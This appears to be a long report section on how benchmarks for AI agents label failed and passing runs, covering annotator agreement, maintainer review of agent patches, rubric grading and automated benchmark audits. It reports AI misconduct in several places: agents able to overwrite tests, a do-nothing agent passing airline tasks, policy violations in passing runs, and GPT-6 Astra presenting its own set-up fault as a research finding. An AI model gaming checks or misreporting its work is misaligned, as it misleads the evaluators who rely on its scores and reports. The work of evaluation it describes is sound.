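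ATBench's checks suggest that many runs fit more than one type of failure. Models wrote each run from a plan that specified the intended type. Before release, two reviewers checked each run and its labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers changed the type of failure for 67 of the 497 unsafe runs (13%). But when three annotators later labelled 50 of these runs from scratch, their labels differed from the final ones 33% of the time.

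The reviewers replaced a label only if the run did not adequately support it, so they could keep a label even when another fitted equally well. Seeing a label first may also have made them more likely to accept it. The same reviewers changed only 5 of 1,000 safe/unsafe verdicts, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the plan had also specified whether each run would be safe.

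The customer-service runs in TrajErrBench show a similar split. Annotators nearly always chose the same step (kappa 0.91), but they agreed much less on whether the error there contradicted the task, the earlier history or something in the step itself (kappa 0.41).

### Which step caused the failure

For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer-science students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which was not repaired before the run ended. A run typically took 30 to 40 minutes to label. When two students labelled the same run, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart in 38.1% of pairs. Near misses explain little of the disagreement, since only 31 of the 185 pairs that differed were within five steps of each other.

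In one of these runs, a team of agents plans a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. The accommodation agent finds several properties but mistakes their nightly prices for two-night totals. It records one at step 73 as "$483 for 2 nights" and another at step 74 as "$317 for 2 nights". The team chooses the second property, and its verifier approves the budget. Two nights there actually cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so the room and flights alone come to $1,230, which is over budget.

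The official answer is step 73, where the misreading first appears. A reader could also defend step 74, because that entry put the trip over budget. A different definition might lead to a much later step. Zhang and colleagues note that TraceElephant, another benchmark, marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and the agent team could have corrected the price until it submitted the plan.

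Annotators probably disagree on the decisive step mostly because of this uncertainty about causes, and much less because they want the agent to do different things. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a pilot sample of 50 failed runs, more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that had not been marked as decisive. Annotators agreed moderately on whether a step was an error (a kappa of 0.54), but less on whether the error was repaired, persisted or had no effect (0.38).

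Evidence of an error also tends to appear late. In the desktop runs, Hu and colleagues found that an error typically became visible 17 steps after the step that caused it. Of the errors that became visible at all, 60% did so only at the final step. Longer runs also seem to reduce agreement. In TrajErrBench, agreement fell from 91.2% on customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, to 66.7% on coding runs, which average 120. The two kinds of work differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

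Practice seems to help annotators agree. In a trial round for LongRCA Bench, students chose the same decisive step in only 24.7% of pairs. Agreement rose to 40.3% in the main round, after the researchers improved how the students searched long logs and recorded evidence without changing the definition of the decisive step. Some of the rise could be due to easier runs. But learning to search a log would do little to reconcile people who wanted different things from the agent.

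A dispute about causes can also, in principle, be settled by experiment. Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the run gone right. Taken literally, this definition would include a harmless early slip, because it assumes that everything afterwards goes right. The guidelines therefore exclude errors that never affected the outcome, so annotators have to judge the effects themselves.

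A team could instead test the cause of a failure by restoring the state just before a disputed step, correcting the action, and letting the agent continue several times. If far more runs succeeded after correcting step 74 than after correcting step 73, that would be good evidence that step 74 caused the failure. This kind of experiment could not settle a matter of preference, such as whether a traveller wants a window seat.

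Some of the disagreement is about convention. Many LongRCA runs involve a planner that gives instructions to other agents, and annotators have to decide whether to blame the planner or the agent that followed a bad instruction. The benchmark's rule is to blame the instruction if it already contained the error. Two students chose the same step 59.0% of the time when they blamed the same agent and 3.8% of the time when they blamed different agents. Zhang and colleagues don't sort the disagreements by cause, so it is unclear how many a clearer convention would remove.

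### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Annotators can agree closely because they were all given the same verdict. The TrajErrBench annotators saw which requirements the customer-service agent had failed to meet, according to τ²-bench. They had to find the step that caused the failure, not decide whether the run deserved to fail. Suppose an agent follows the stricter reading of an airline's policy and refuses a travel certificate for a delayed flight because the customer is keeping the booking. Three annotators who are told that the certificate is missing would probably all mark the refusal as the decisive error, even though the agent's reading is defensible.

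LongRCA Bench may have the same problem. It includes 128 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and only three of the final labels place responsibility on the human side of the log. Yet OpenAI's reviewers had counted between 27% and 34% of the tasks in that benchmark as broken. Under the LongRCA rules, annotators can trace a failure to the task only if the instruction and the official test explicitly contradict each other. A test that checks for an unstated detail doesn't meet this condition, so annotators are likely to attribute the failures it causes to an agent.

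Even the hotel price is less clear than the label suggests. Prices in that benchmark are nightly, but the search result did not include a unit. If the agents had no other way to learn it, reading the price as the total for two nights may have been reasonable, no matter how many annotators agree on step 73. The benchmark's evaluator had failed the trip for other reasons and never checked the budget.

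Raters can also agree because they follow the same convention. The annotators of the desktop runs read a set of grading rules first. Under one rule, an agent passes if it reaches the required result by another method, even if the criterion names a particular application. Two annotators who apply this rule will both pass an agent that sent an email from the command line. A user who asked for the mail program because they wanted to read the draft first might not be satisfied.

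Draft labels are another possible source of agreement. The TrajErrBench annotators saw the steps that three language models had proposed before they chose one. GPT-5.4's drafts matched the final label on 55.8% of the coding runs. When the researchers tested the same model on those runs without details of the failing tests, it matched only 10.5%. The extra information must account for some of that difference, but annotators may also have adopted the drafts.

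Annotators could have chosen among the three drafts without looking much further, even though, as Qi and colleagues point out, the models' match rates varied widely and no single model consistently determined the labels. A team could measure this by hiding the drafts from a random third of its annotators. The LongRCA students saw only factual summaries of each run, with no suggested cause. A summary can still leave out an important step, but it is less likely to lead everyone to the same answer.

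### What benchmarks lose when they remove disputes

Researchers often remove items that people cannot label consistently. AURA-Eval's final filter removed about 40 of 1,289 items because the requests were malformed or underspecified. Underspecified requests can be more useful than malformed ones, which must be removed because nobody can grade the responses.

Suppose a user asks a smart-home agent to switch off "everything I don't need tonight", and the agent switches off the internet router. One rater accepts this because the user will be asleep. Another objects because the security camera needs a connection. Neither has missed anything, and their disagreement shows that the rating should depend on whether the user needs the camera online tonight. The deployer could add a list of protected devices or have the agent ask. Dropping the item would leave the benchmark unable to test whether agents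 notice missing information.

Removing disputed items also raises the published agreement. For the coding part of TrajErrBench, three annotators labelled each of 110 runs. The researchers dropped the 24 runs on which no two annotators chose the same step, then calculated the 66.7% from the other 86. Since no pair agreed on the dropped runs, the figure for all 110 is:

$$\frac{0.667 \times 86 + 0 \times 24}{110} \approx 0.52$$

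The filter kept a run only if at least one of its three pairs of annotators agreed, so the published agreement figure could not have been lower than 33%. The same numbers imply that all three annotators chose the same step on about 43 runs, or 39% of the original 110. On the other 43 runs in the benchmark, a majority vote removed one annotator's answer. That answer may have been a mistake or a second plausible cause, and readers can't tell which from the final label.

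The pilot study of individual errors used an even stricter rule. A step counted as an error only if all three annotators marked it and cited evidence, and the researchers treated every disagreement as "no error". This keeps weak complaints out of the data, but it also records a mistake that only two annotators noticed as a correct step. The count of 381 errors is therefore probably too low.

A benchmark without disputed runs is easier to score, but it can mislead developers who use it to choose a tool for diagnosing failures, because they will apply the tool to all their failed runs, including those with several plausible causes. MP-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an alternative, accepts more than one plausible step.

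Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the disputed labels affected their results. For each of the 294 runs with several annotations, they picked one student's answer at random and scored six diagnostic methods against it, then repeated this 10,000 times. The same method found the exact step most often every time, although its score mostly varied between 21.1% and 25.9% depending on which answers were picked.

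This test needs the original labels, so a benchmark should publish them along with the final ones. It should also report how many runs it removed for each reason. LongRCA Bench excluded 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Of these reasons, only unresolved ambiguity suggests that the run itself has more than one defensible answer.

### How to read an agreement figure

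Four questions help a reader judge what an agreement figure means:

1. Which question did the raters answer? AURA-Eval reports an overall alpha of 0.742, but this pools three questions with different sets of labels. A label such as "safe" can never match "asks for confirmation" by chance, so pooling lowers the expected agreement and raises alpha. The average of the three separate alphas is about 0.67, and the lowest is 0.51.
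2. Who were the raters? In most of these studies they were students, usually of computer science or AI. They can tell whether an agent booked the wrong date. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of what an airline or its customers would accept.
3. What did the raters see? Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's official score on a set of desktop tasks was 45.1%, based largely on screenshots. It rose to 85.0% when a judge could also read the agent's commands and their output. The higher score also allows three attempts, which explains some of the rise. Still, people who see only screenshots could agree that an agent failed when the missing evidence shows that it succeeded.
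4. What did the researchers remove before they calculated the figure? In AURA-Eval's validation, the verdict of five model judges matched the human label on 76.5% of samples. This excludes 17 of the 243 samples, nearly all because the judges had no leading answer, and 16 of those 17 were about whether the agent recognised the risk. On samples where all five judges agreed, the match was 97.7%. A team that quotes only the last figure is describing its easiest cases.

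## Grading quality where competent reviewers differ

An agent's work can pass every test and still be rejected. Maintainers may refuse a patch that fixes the bug, and a client may send back a report whose facts are all correct. Scale AI, a data company, sorted failed submissions from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. It found that 45.6% fell below the professional standard a client would accept, 35.7% included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos or empty folders, and 17.6% had technical faults.

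Delivering an empty folder is an objective error however the job is interpreted. "Below professional standard" is harder to classify, because it can mean botched work or competent work in a style the client dislikes. The figures come from older agents, the best of which completed only 2.5% of the projects, but graders of newer agents still have to classify such complaints.

### Maintainers and 296 agent patches

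The best evidence on code comes from a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The benchmark has 95 tasks from these three projects. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe agents from 2024 and 2025.

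The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each fix. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They could not run the usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

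Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR added a control. Among the agents' patches it placed 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, without revealing that they had been accepted before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's attempts, the adjusted score is:

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50$$

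The agent has reached half the acceptance rate of human work that was good enough to merge. Agents scored an average of 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the hidden tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

METR also found weak evidence that agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. That difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field when they were released.

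### What the human baseline assumes

Dividing the agent's acceptance rate by 68% treats the rejected human patches as good work that maintainers turned down because their decisions are noisy. The result is the true share of good agent patches only if maintainers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the agent's patches were good, because (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

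The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between about 43% and 63%. METR acknowledges that its margins of error omit this uncertainty. The baseline may be too high if some maintainers recognised a patch that was already in their project, or too low if some applied stricter standards than the project had when it merged the patch.

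Not all of the noise is due to carelessness. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated around 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there. Many of the rejections were therefore probably about final details, on which two good maintainers can differ. METR also attributes part of the result to subjectivity in the last stage of review.

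The study could not separate mistakes from differences in preference, because the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, and Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each. If both scikit-learn maintainers had reviewed the same patches and explained their verdicts, their disagreements would have shown which objections were personal. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but these figures don't show whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

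Maintainers' objections to small details explain only part of the gap. When METR counted every patch that maintainers estimated to be more than 80% complete as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the gap was therefore work that maintainers considered nearly ready, and the rest was work with larger problems.

### Errors, house standards and taste

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed at its core function, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two are usually objective errors, because a bug report doesn't normally permit a patch that leaves the bug in place or damages another feature. There are exceptions, since a maintainer may expect a fix to cover a case that the report never mentioned.

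"Code quality" is a mixture. METR uses it for verbose code, bad style and failure to follow the project's standards, which need different verdicts:

| Objection to a working patch | Kind of objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks a rule in the project's style guide | Written house standard | Objective error |
| It ignores a pattern that all the neighbouring files follow | Visible house standard | Objective error |
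| It adds a helper function where the maintainers have privately agreed not to | Unwritten house standard | Preference-dependent |
| It uses twelve lines where this maintainer would use eight | Taste | Preference-dependent |

The cases in the table are invented. The people who run a project share a house standard, while taste belongs to a particular reviewer. To tell them apart, a team can show the patch to a second maintainer of the same project without the first one's comments. If both object for the same reason, the standard is probably shared, though breaking it is an error only if the agent could have known about it.

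Code quality is worth grading even though some of it is a matter of taste. In METR's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than the Anthropic models. A team that ignored quality would have missed these differences, which matter to anyone who has to maintain the code. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of these problems, so some of the rejections may be due more to the instructions than to the model.

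### Why the maintainers found so few unfair tests

For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches on 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI's audit of hard tasks found overly narrow tests in 35.5% of them. Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests on tasks they had flagged, and 61% of the failed patches then passed.

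Much of the difference comes from sampling, because both of those teams looked where unfair tests were most likely. METR's 31 patches, from a pilot and a later check, were not a random sample either. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The narrow tests OpenAI found amount to about 10% of the whole benchmark, well within that range.

The reviewers were also answering different questions. Auditors check whether a test could reject a correct solution, while maintainers decide whether to merge a particular patch. A maintainer may reject a patch as too untidy even if it failed the test only because a function had the wrong name, and that rejection would not reveal that the test was unfair.

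When METR corrects for the 3.7%, its main result changes little. A higher rate would matter more. About 42% of the attempts failed the tests, so if a tenth of those were good enough to merge, the 24-point gap would shrink by about 4 points, to about 20.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a rubric

Maintainers can also write down in advance what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request and the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style, much as a new contributor would.

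Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers. A patch fails a blocker, and scores zero, if it has a fault that would make the maintainer refuse it, such as a wrong result or a change to unrelated files. Otherwise its score depends on the weight of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

The graders use ordinary tests to check behaviour, and a model adapts these tests when a valid solution uses different names. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which confirms that they detect the problem. A separate check limits which files the agent may change and how much it may change them, and a model judges style against the maintainer's written criteria.

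Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a good score with a wrong solution and then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If the valid alternative fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores rank them correctly.

Even so, a working patch can fail because of a blocker. In one task, the agent has to "encapsulate all warning logs" in a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error, the channel where the warnings were meant to go. The patch fails even though the output is the same as if every line had gone through the function.

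Lu and colleagues point out that if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of a warning will go to one place and the rest to another. The request gives this objection some support, since a warning that is only partly inside the function is not fully encapsulated. A developer could answer that only the first line carries the "warning:" label the request mentions, and that the patch replaced all of those. The maintainer's reading is stronger, but the developer's also seems admissible, so the choice is preference-dependent. It would have been an error if the request had also said that every line of a warning must go through the function. The blocker records how much the fault matters to the maintainer, not whether the agent was wrong.

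### What FrontierCode 2.0 adds

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. For instance, if a request reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent finds and fixes both.

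If an agent fixes a bug only where the user reported it, and the same bug occurs elsewhere, whether the narrower fix is an error depends on the specification. If the project's guidelines call for fixing a bug wherever it occurs, the agent should have done so. Without such a rule, a competent developer might fix only the reported instance, especially if the guidelines call for small patches. That developer would probably mention the other instance, but a grader that examines only the patch gives no credit for mentioning it.

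Scores fell on the new version, and by different amounts:

| Model | Fall in points | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.1 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.5 | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 19.0 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 21.2 | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.5 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria. The share of patches that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

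Adding blockers lowers scores even when agents make no more mistakes per criterion. Suppose an agent meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all of them on 59% of tasks with five blockers and on 48% of tasks with seven. This effect and the larger tasks could each partly explain the lower scores on FrontierCode 2.0.

Merged code is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the benchmark's new tasks, the official solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding subtle faults in the originals. Grading those original changes with the same rubrics would be a useful control. If many failed a blocker, the benchmark's standard for agents would be higher than the one the projects had applied to people.

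Outsiders can't easily run that control, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassified attempts than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they give the same figure for wrongly accepted attempts alone. Only the first claim would mean that the rubrics are also fairer to unusual but valid solutions.

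### A standard that belongs to one employer

Epoch AI has graded agents by what it expects of its own staff. *How close is AI to taking my job*, which describes an early trial, calls this kind of evaluation subjective. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models took the full test in October 2026, attempting 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no help.

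Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if it had come from an employee. The items a model meets may also be the easy ones, so 65% doesn't mean about two thirds of the work is done.

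In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget of tokens (units of text). As a result, 22% of runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models. This is an objective error, because a fault in the set-up is not a discovery under any reading of a research task.

In the other example, Claude Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The samples were part of the specification, so a chart that clearly departs from what they have in common breaches a house standard. Without the samples, a client who wanted every detail on one page might have preferred the crowded version, unless it was too cluttered for anyone to read.

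*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Grading against an employer's own standard can therefore show differences between models that general benchmarks miss. Because there were so few tasks, though, the same model may not be the better one for another employer.

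The standard also affects what Epoch does. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is a sensible use of a deployer's rubric, but it makes average scores hard to compare over time. If a team removes each task once agents can do it, the average may stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

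### Asking experts which piece of work is better

OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses pairwise comparisons instead of judgments of whether work is acceptable. An experienced professional compares a model's work with a human expert's work on the same task, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI reported 71% agreement between human graders, and 66% between an automated grader and the humans. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

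That is moderate agreement at best, which is unsurprising when both pieces of work are competent. Comparison has a clear advantage over the maintainers' accept-or-reject decisions, because a strict expert and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. It also doesn't need a measured baseline like METR's 68%, because human work of equal quality should win half the time.

A preference between two pieces of work is a poor guide to whether either contains errors. Suppose an accountant compares two reports with correct totals and chooses the one with the shorter summary. The losing report contains no error. In the next pair, both totals are wrong and the accountant chooses the tidier report, so the winner contains an error. Each comparison is recorded as one win and one loss, so the score doesn't show which reports contain errors. Graders can avoid this confusion by marking each report as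 acceptable or not before choosing between them.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, with known-good human work mixed in | How often reviewers would use the agent's work, allowing for their strictness | The baseline is costly to measure and combines slips with taste |
| Comparison with an expert's work | Whether reviewers prefer the agent's work to a person's | Both pieces may be good, or both bad |
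| Rubric written by the deployer | Whether the work meets one organisation's standard | The rubric may contain demands that the agent never saw |

A deployer deciding whether to use an agent will usually learn most from its own rubric, since it will have to use the results. A team comparing agents for many customers has less reason to adopt one organisation's standard and would do better with experts from several. In both cases, it helps to grade human work already known to be good, because this shows when a standard is one that even accepted work doesn't meet.

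The control must be large enough to measure how often reviewers accept known-good work. If that rate is about 68%, a team needs about 84 pieces to measure it to within 10 percentage points and about 334 to measure it to within 5. A smaller team can still put a dozen known-good pieces through its rubric and read the reasons for each rejection. If reviewers keep rejecting them for breaking the same unwritten rule, the team should add that rule to the agent's instructions or remove it from the rubric.

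The rubric should also give each item's source: the request, a written or visible house standard, or the reviewer's own judgment. Suppose an agent meets 13 of 20 items, and four of the seven it missed come from the reviewer's judgment alone. The agent scores 65%, but the team has found at most three errors. The team can ask the agent's developers to fix those, and decide for itself whether to add the other four items to the instructions.

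## Sorting failed runs and reporting the score

After an evaluation, a team still has to work out how many of the failed runs were errors by the agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that click and type in ordinary software. They re-read 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong.

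### Deciding whose failure it was

The reviewers start by giving each failed run one of four labels:

- agent failure, if the run does not satisfy the task and a human grader would also reject it
- wrongly rejected run, if the result satisfies the task but the checker refused it
- broken task, if the task is impossible, the expected answer is out of date, or the environment kept the agent from finishing
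- unclear, if the record does not settle the matter

Reviewers diagnose the agent only in runs with the first label, looking for the earliest decisive fault in its planning, its actions or its checking of results. Labelling comes first because a reviewer who sets out to find the agent's mistake will usually find one. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, one task is to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data. A reviewer who started with diagnosis could easily have described the agent's fruitless search as a planning fault.

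Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers: the 74 where the models had disagreed about the label or the diagnosis, and 30 where they had agreed. The final labels for these 104 runs came from the human labels, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

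| Benchmark | Failed runs | Wrong verdicts | Wrongly rejected | Broken | Agent failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 122 | 5 |

The overall figure has a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. It is a share of the runs marked as fails, not of all runs, so if an agent fails 40% of a benchmark's tasks, about 6% of all verdicts on its runs would be wrong in this way.

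WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate of wrong verdicts, for different reasons. WebArena compares many answers with stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one search for a restaurant ended in a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena checks records in business software and had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but with so few runs its true rate could be as high as 14%.

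The labels are uncertain. The two models agreed on 92.7% of the first-stage labels (kappa 0.71) but much less on the diagnoses (kappa 0.41), much as people do when they label agent runs. On the 104 jointly reviewed runs, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59. The share of verdicts that labelers called wrong on those runs ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for this disagreement, so 15.3% is best read as a rough figure.

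Reviewers also need the full record of a run, including screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A team that keeps only text logs will miss many of its grader's mistakes.

### Where preference-dependent runs go

None of the four labels fits a run that some admissible readings of the task accept and others reject. A reviewer who shares the benchmark's reading will call the run an agent failure, and one who shares the agent's reading will call it wrongly rejected. "Unclear" is for missing evidence, and a task is not broken if the agent could finish it. Some of the disagreement between the human groups may come from such runs, but the published labels cannot show how much.

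*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a WebArena task near the boundary. The user wants the highest rated product in a category for under $20. According to the answer key, the site cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. No rating can beat 100%, so this run was wrongly rejected. But suppose the agent had passed over that product, which had one review, for another with a 96% rating from 400 customers. Some users would count the second product as the highest rated and others would not, so that purchase would be preference-dependent.

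Preference-dependent runs need their own label because the remedy is for someone with authority to decide what they want. For other failed runs, the team fixes the check if it wrongly rejected the run, the task or environment if either was broken, and the agent if it made an error.

With this label added, a reviewer can sort a failed run in four steps:

1. Check whether the record shows what the agent was told and what it did. If it doesn't, mark the run as undetermined.
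2. Check whether a competent person could have completed the task in the same environment. If not, the task is broken.
3. Compare the result with each admissible reading. If all of them accept it, the grader wrongly rejected the run. If none does, the agent made an error. If they differ, the run is preference-dependent, and the reviewer writes down one reading on each side.
4. Diagnose the agent's errors, and only those.

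Developers can then use the diagnoses to decide what to fix in the agent. In the computer-use audit, the most common fault was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 of the 122 agent failures. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

### Why passes need the same treatment

The audit covered only fails, and its authors acknowledge that it cannot show how many passes are wrong. Other work suggests that there are many. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task really requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a pass really means success, and how the benchmark reports its results. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps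 in their reporting. Most of the new faults that the researchers measured made agents look better than they were:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes wherever the right outcome is no change | 38% success for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% is possible without solving a task |
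| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Overstates correct code by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Some checks accept irrelevant extra text or an empty reply | Overstates success by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one agent's success by 28 points |

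The first two rows show what a grader would accept from an agent that did nothing or cheated, not how often real agents benefited. Somebody has to read passing runs to find that out. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-read 30 runs that human annotators had labelled as successes and rejected eight. In one of the rejected runs, the task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one pictured with a phone screenshot.

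Agents can also break rules in runs that pass. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks on τ²-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined 32 passing GPT-5 runs that a model judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 30, including offers of compensation that the policy did not authorise. The airline policy in these benchmarks has several ambiguous clauses, including one about compensation, so reviewers should also test such findings against every admissible reading of the policy.

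A team can look for lenient checks without waiting for an agent to exploit them. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) remove a piece from a correct solution and test whether the grader still gives it full marks. They consider the checks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the strongest they examined, but 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to a fix with one block of changes missing. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, an evaluator for a data-processing task compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

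The rate of wrong passes also varies by agent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of unearned passes, reports violation rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranging from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team therefore has to sample each agent's passes instead of taking the same few points off every score.

### What automated audits find

Models can do much of the searching for faulty tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the instructions, environment and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share flagged for major faults was lowest for mathematics (13.2%) and highest for safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%). For benchmarks of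 agents and tool use, it was 20.6%.

People then checked 56 of the major findings, from 12 leading benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held for all the major findings, the auditor would have found a real major fault in between 19% and 23% of all the tasks. But the auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired 21, and an audit that also read agents' runs found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

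An even cheaper option is *BenchGuard*, an auditor that compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped validate. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one task, the instructions ask for drugs written as SMILES, a text code for molecules, but the grading script looks for names such as "Foscarnet".

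On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had corrected, while the best single model found 13. The five also found a fault the experts had missed: one reference solution silently drops two samples. Another reference solution adjusts for sex, although this isn't in the instructions. If a competent analyst could reasonably leave out that adjustment, an agent that does so and gets a different number has not made an error.

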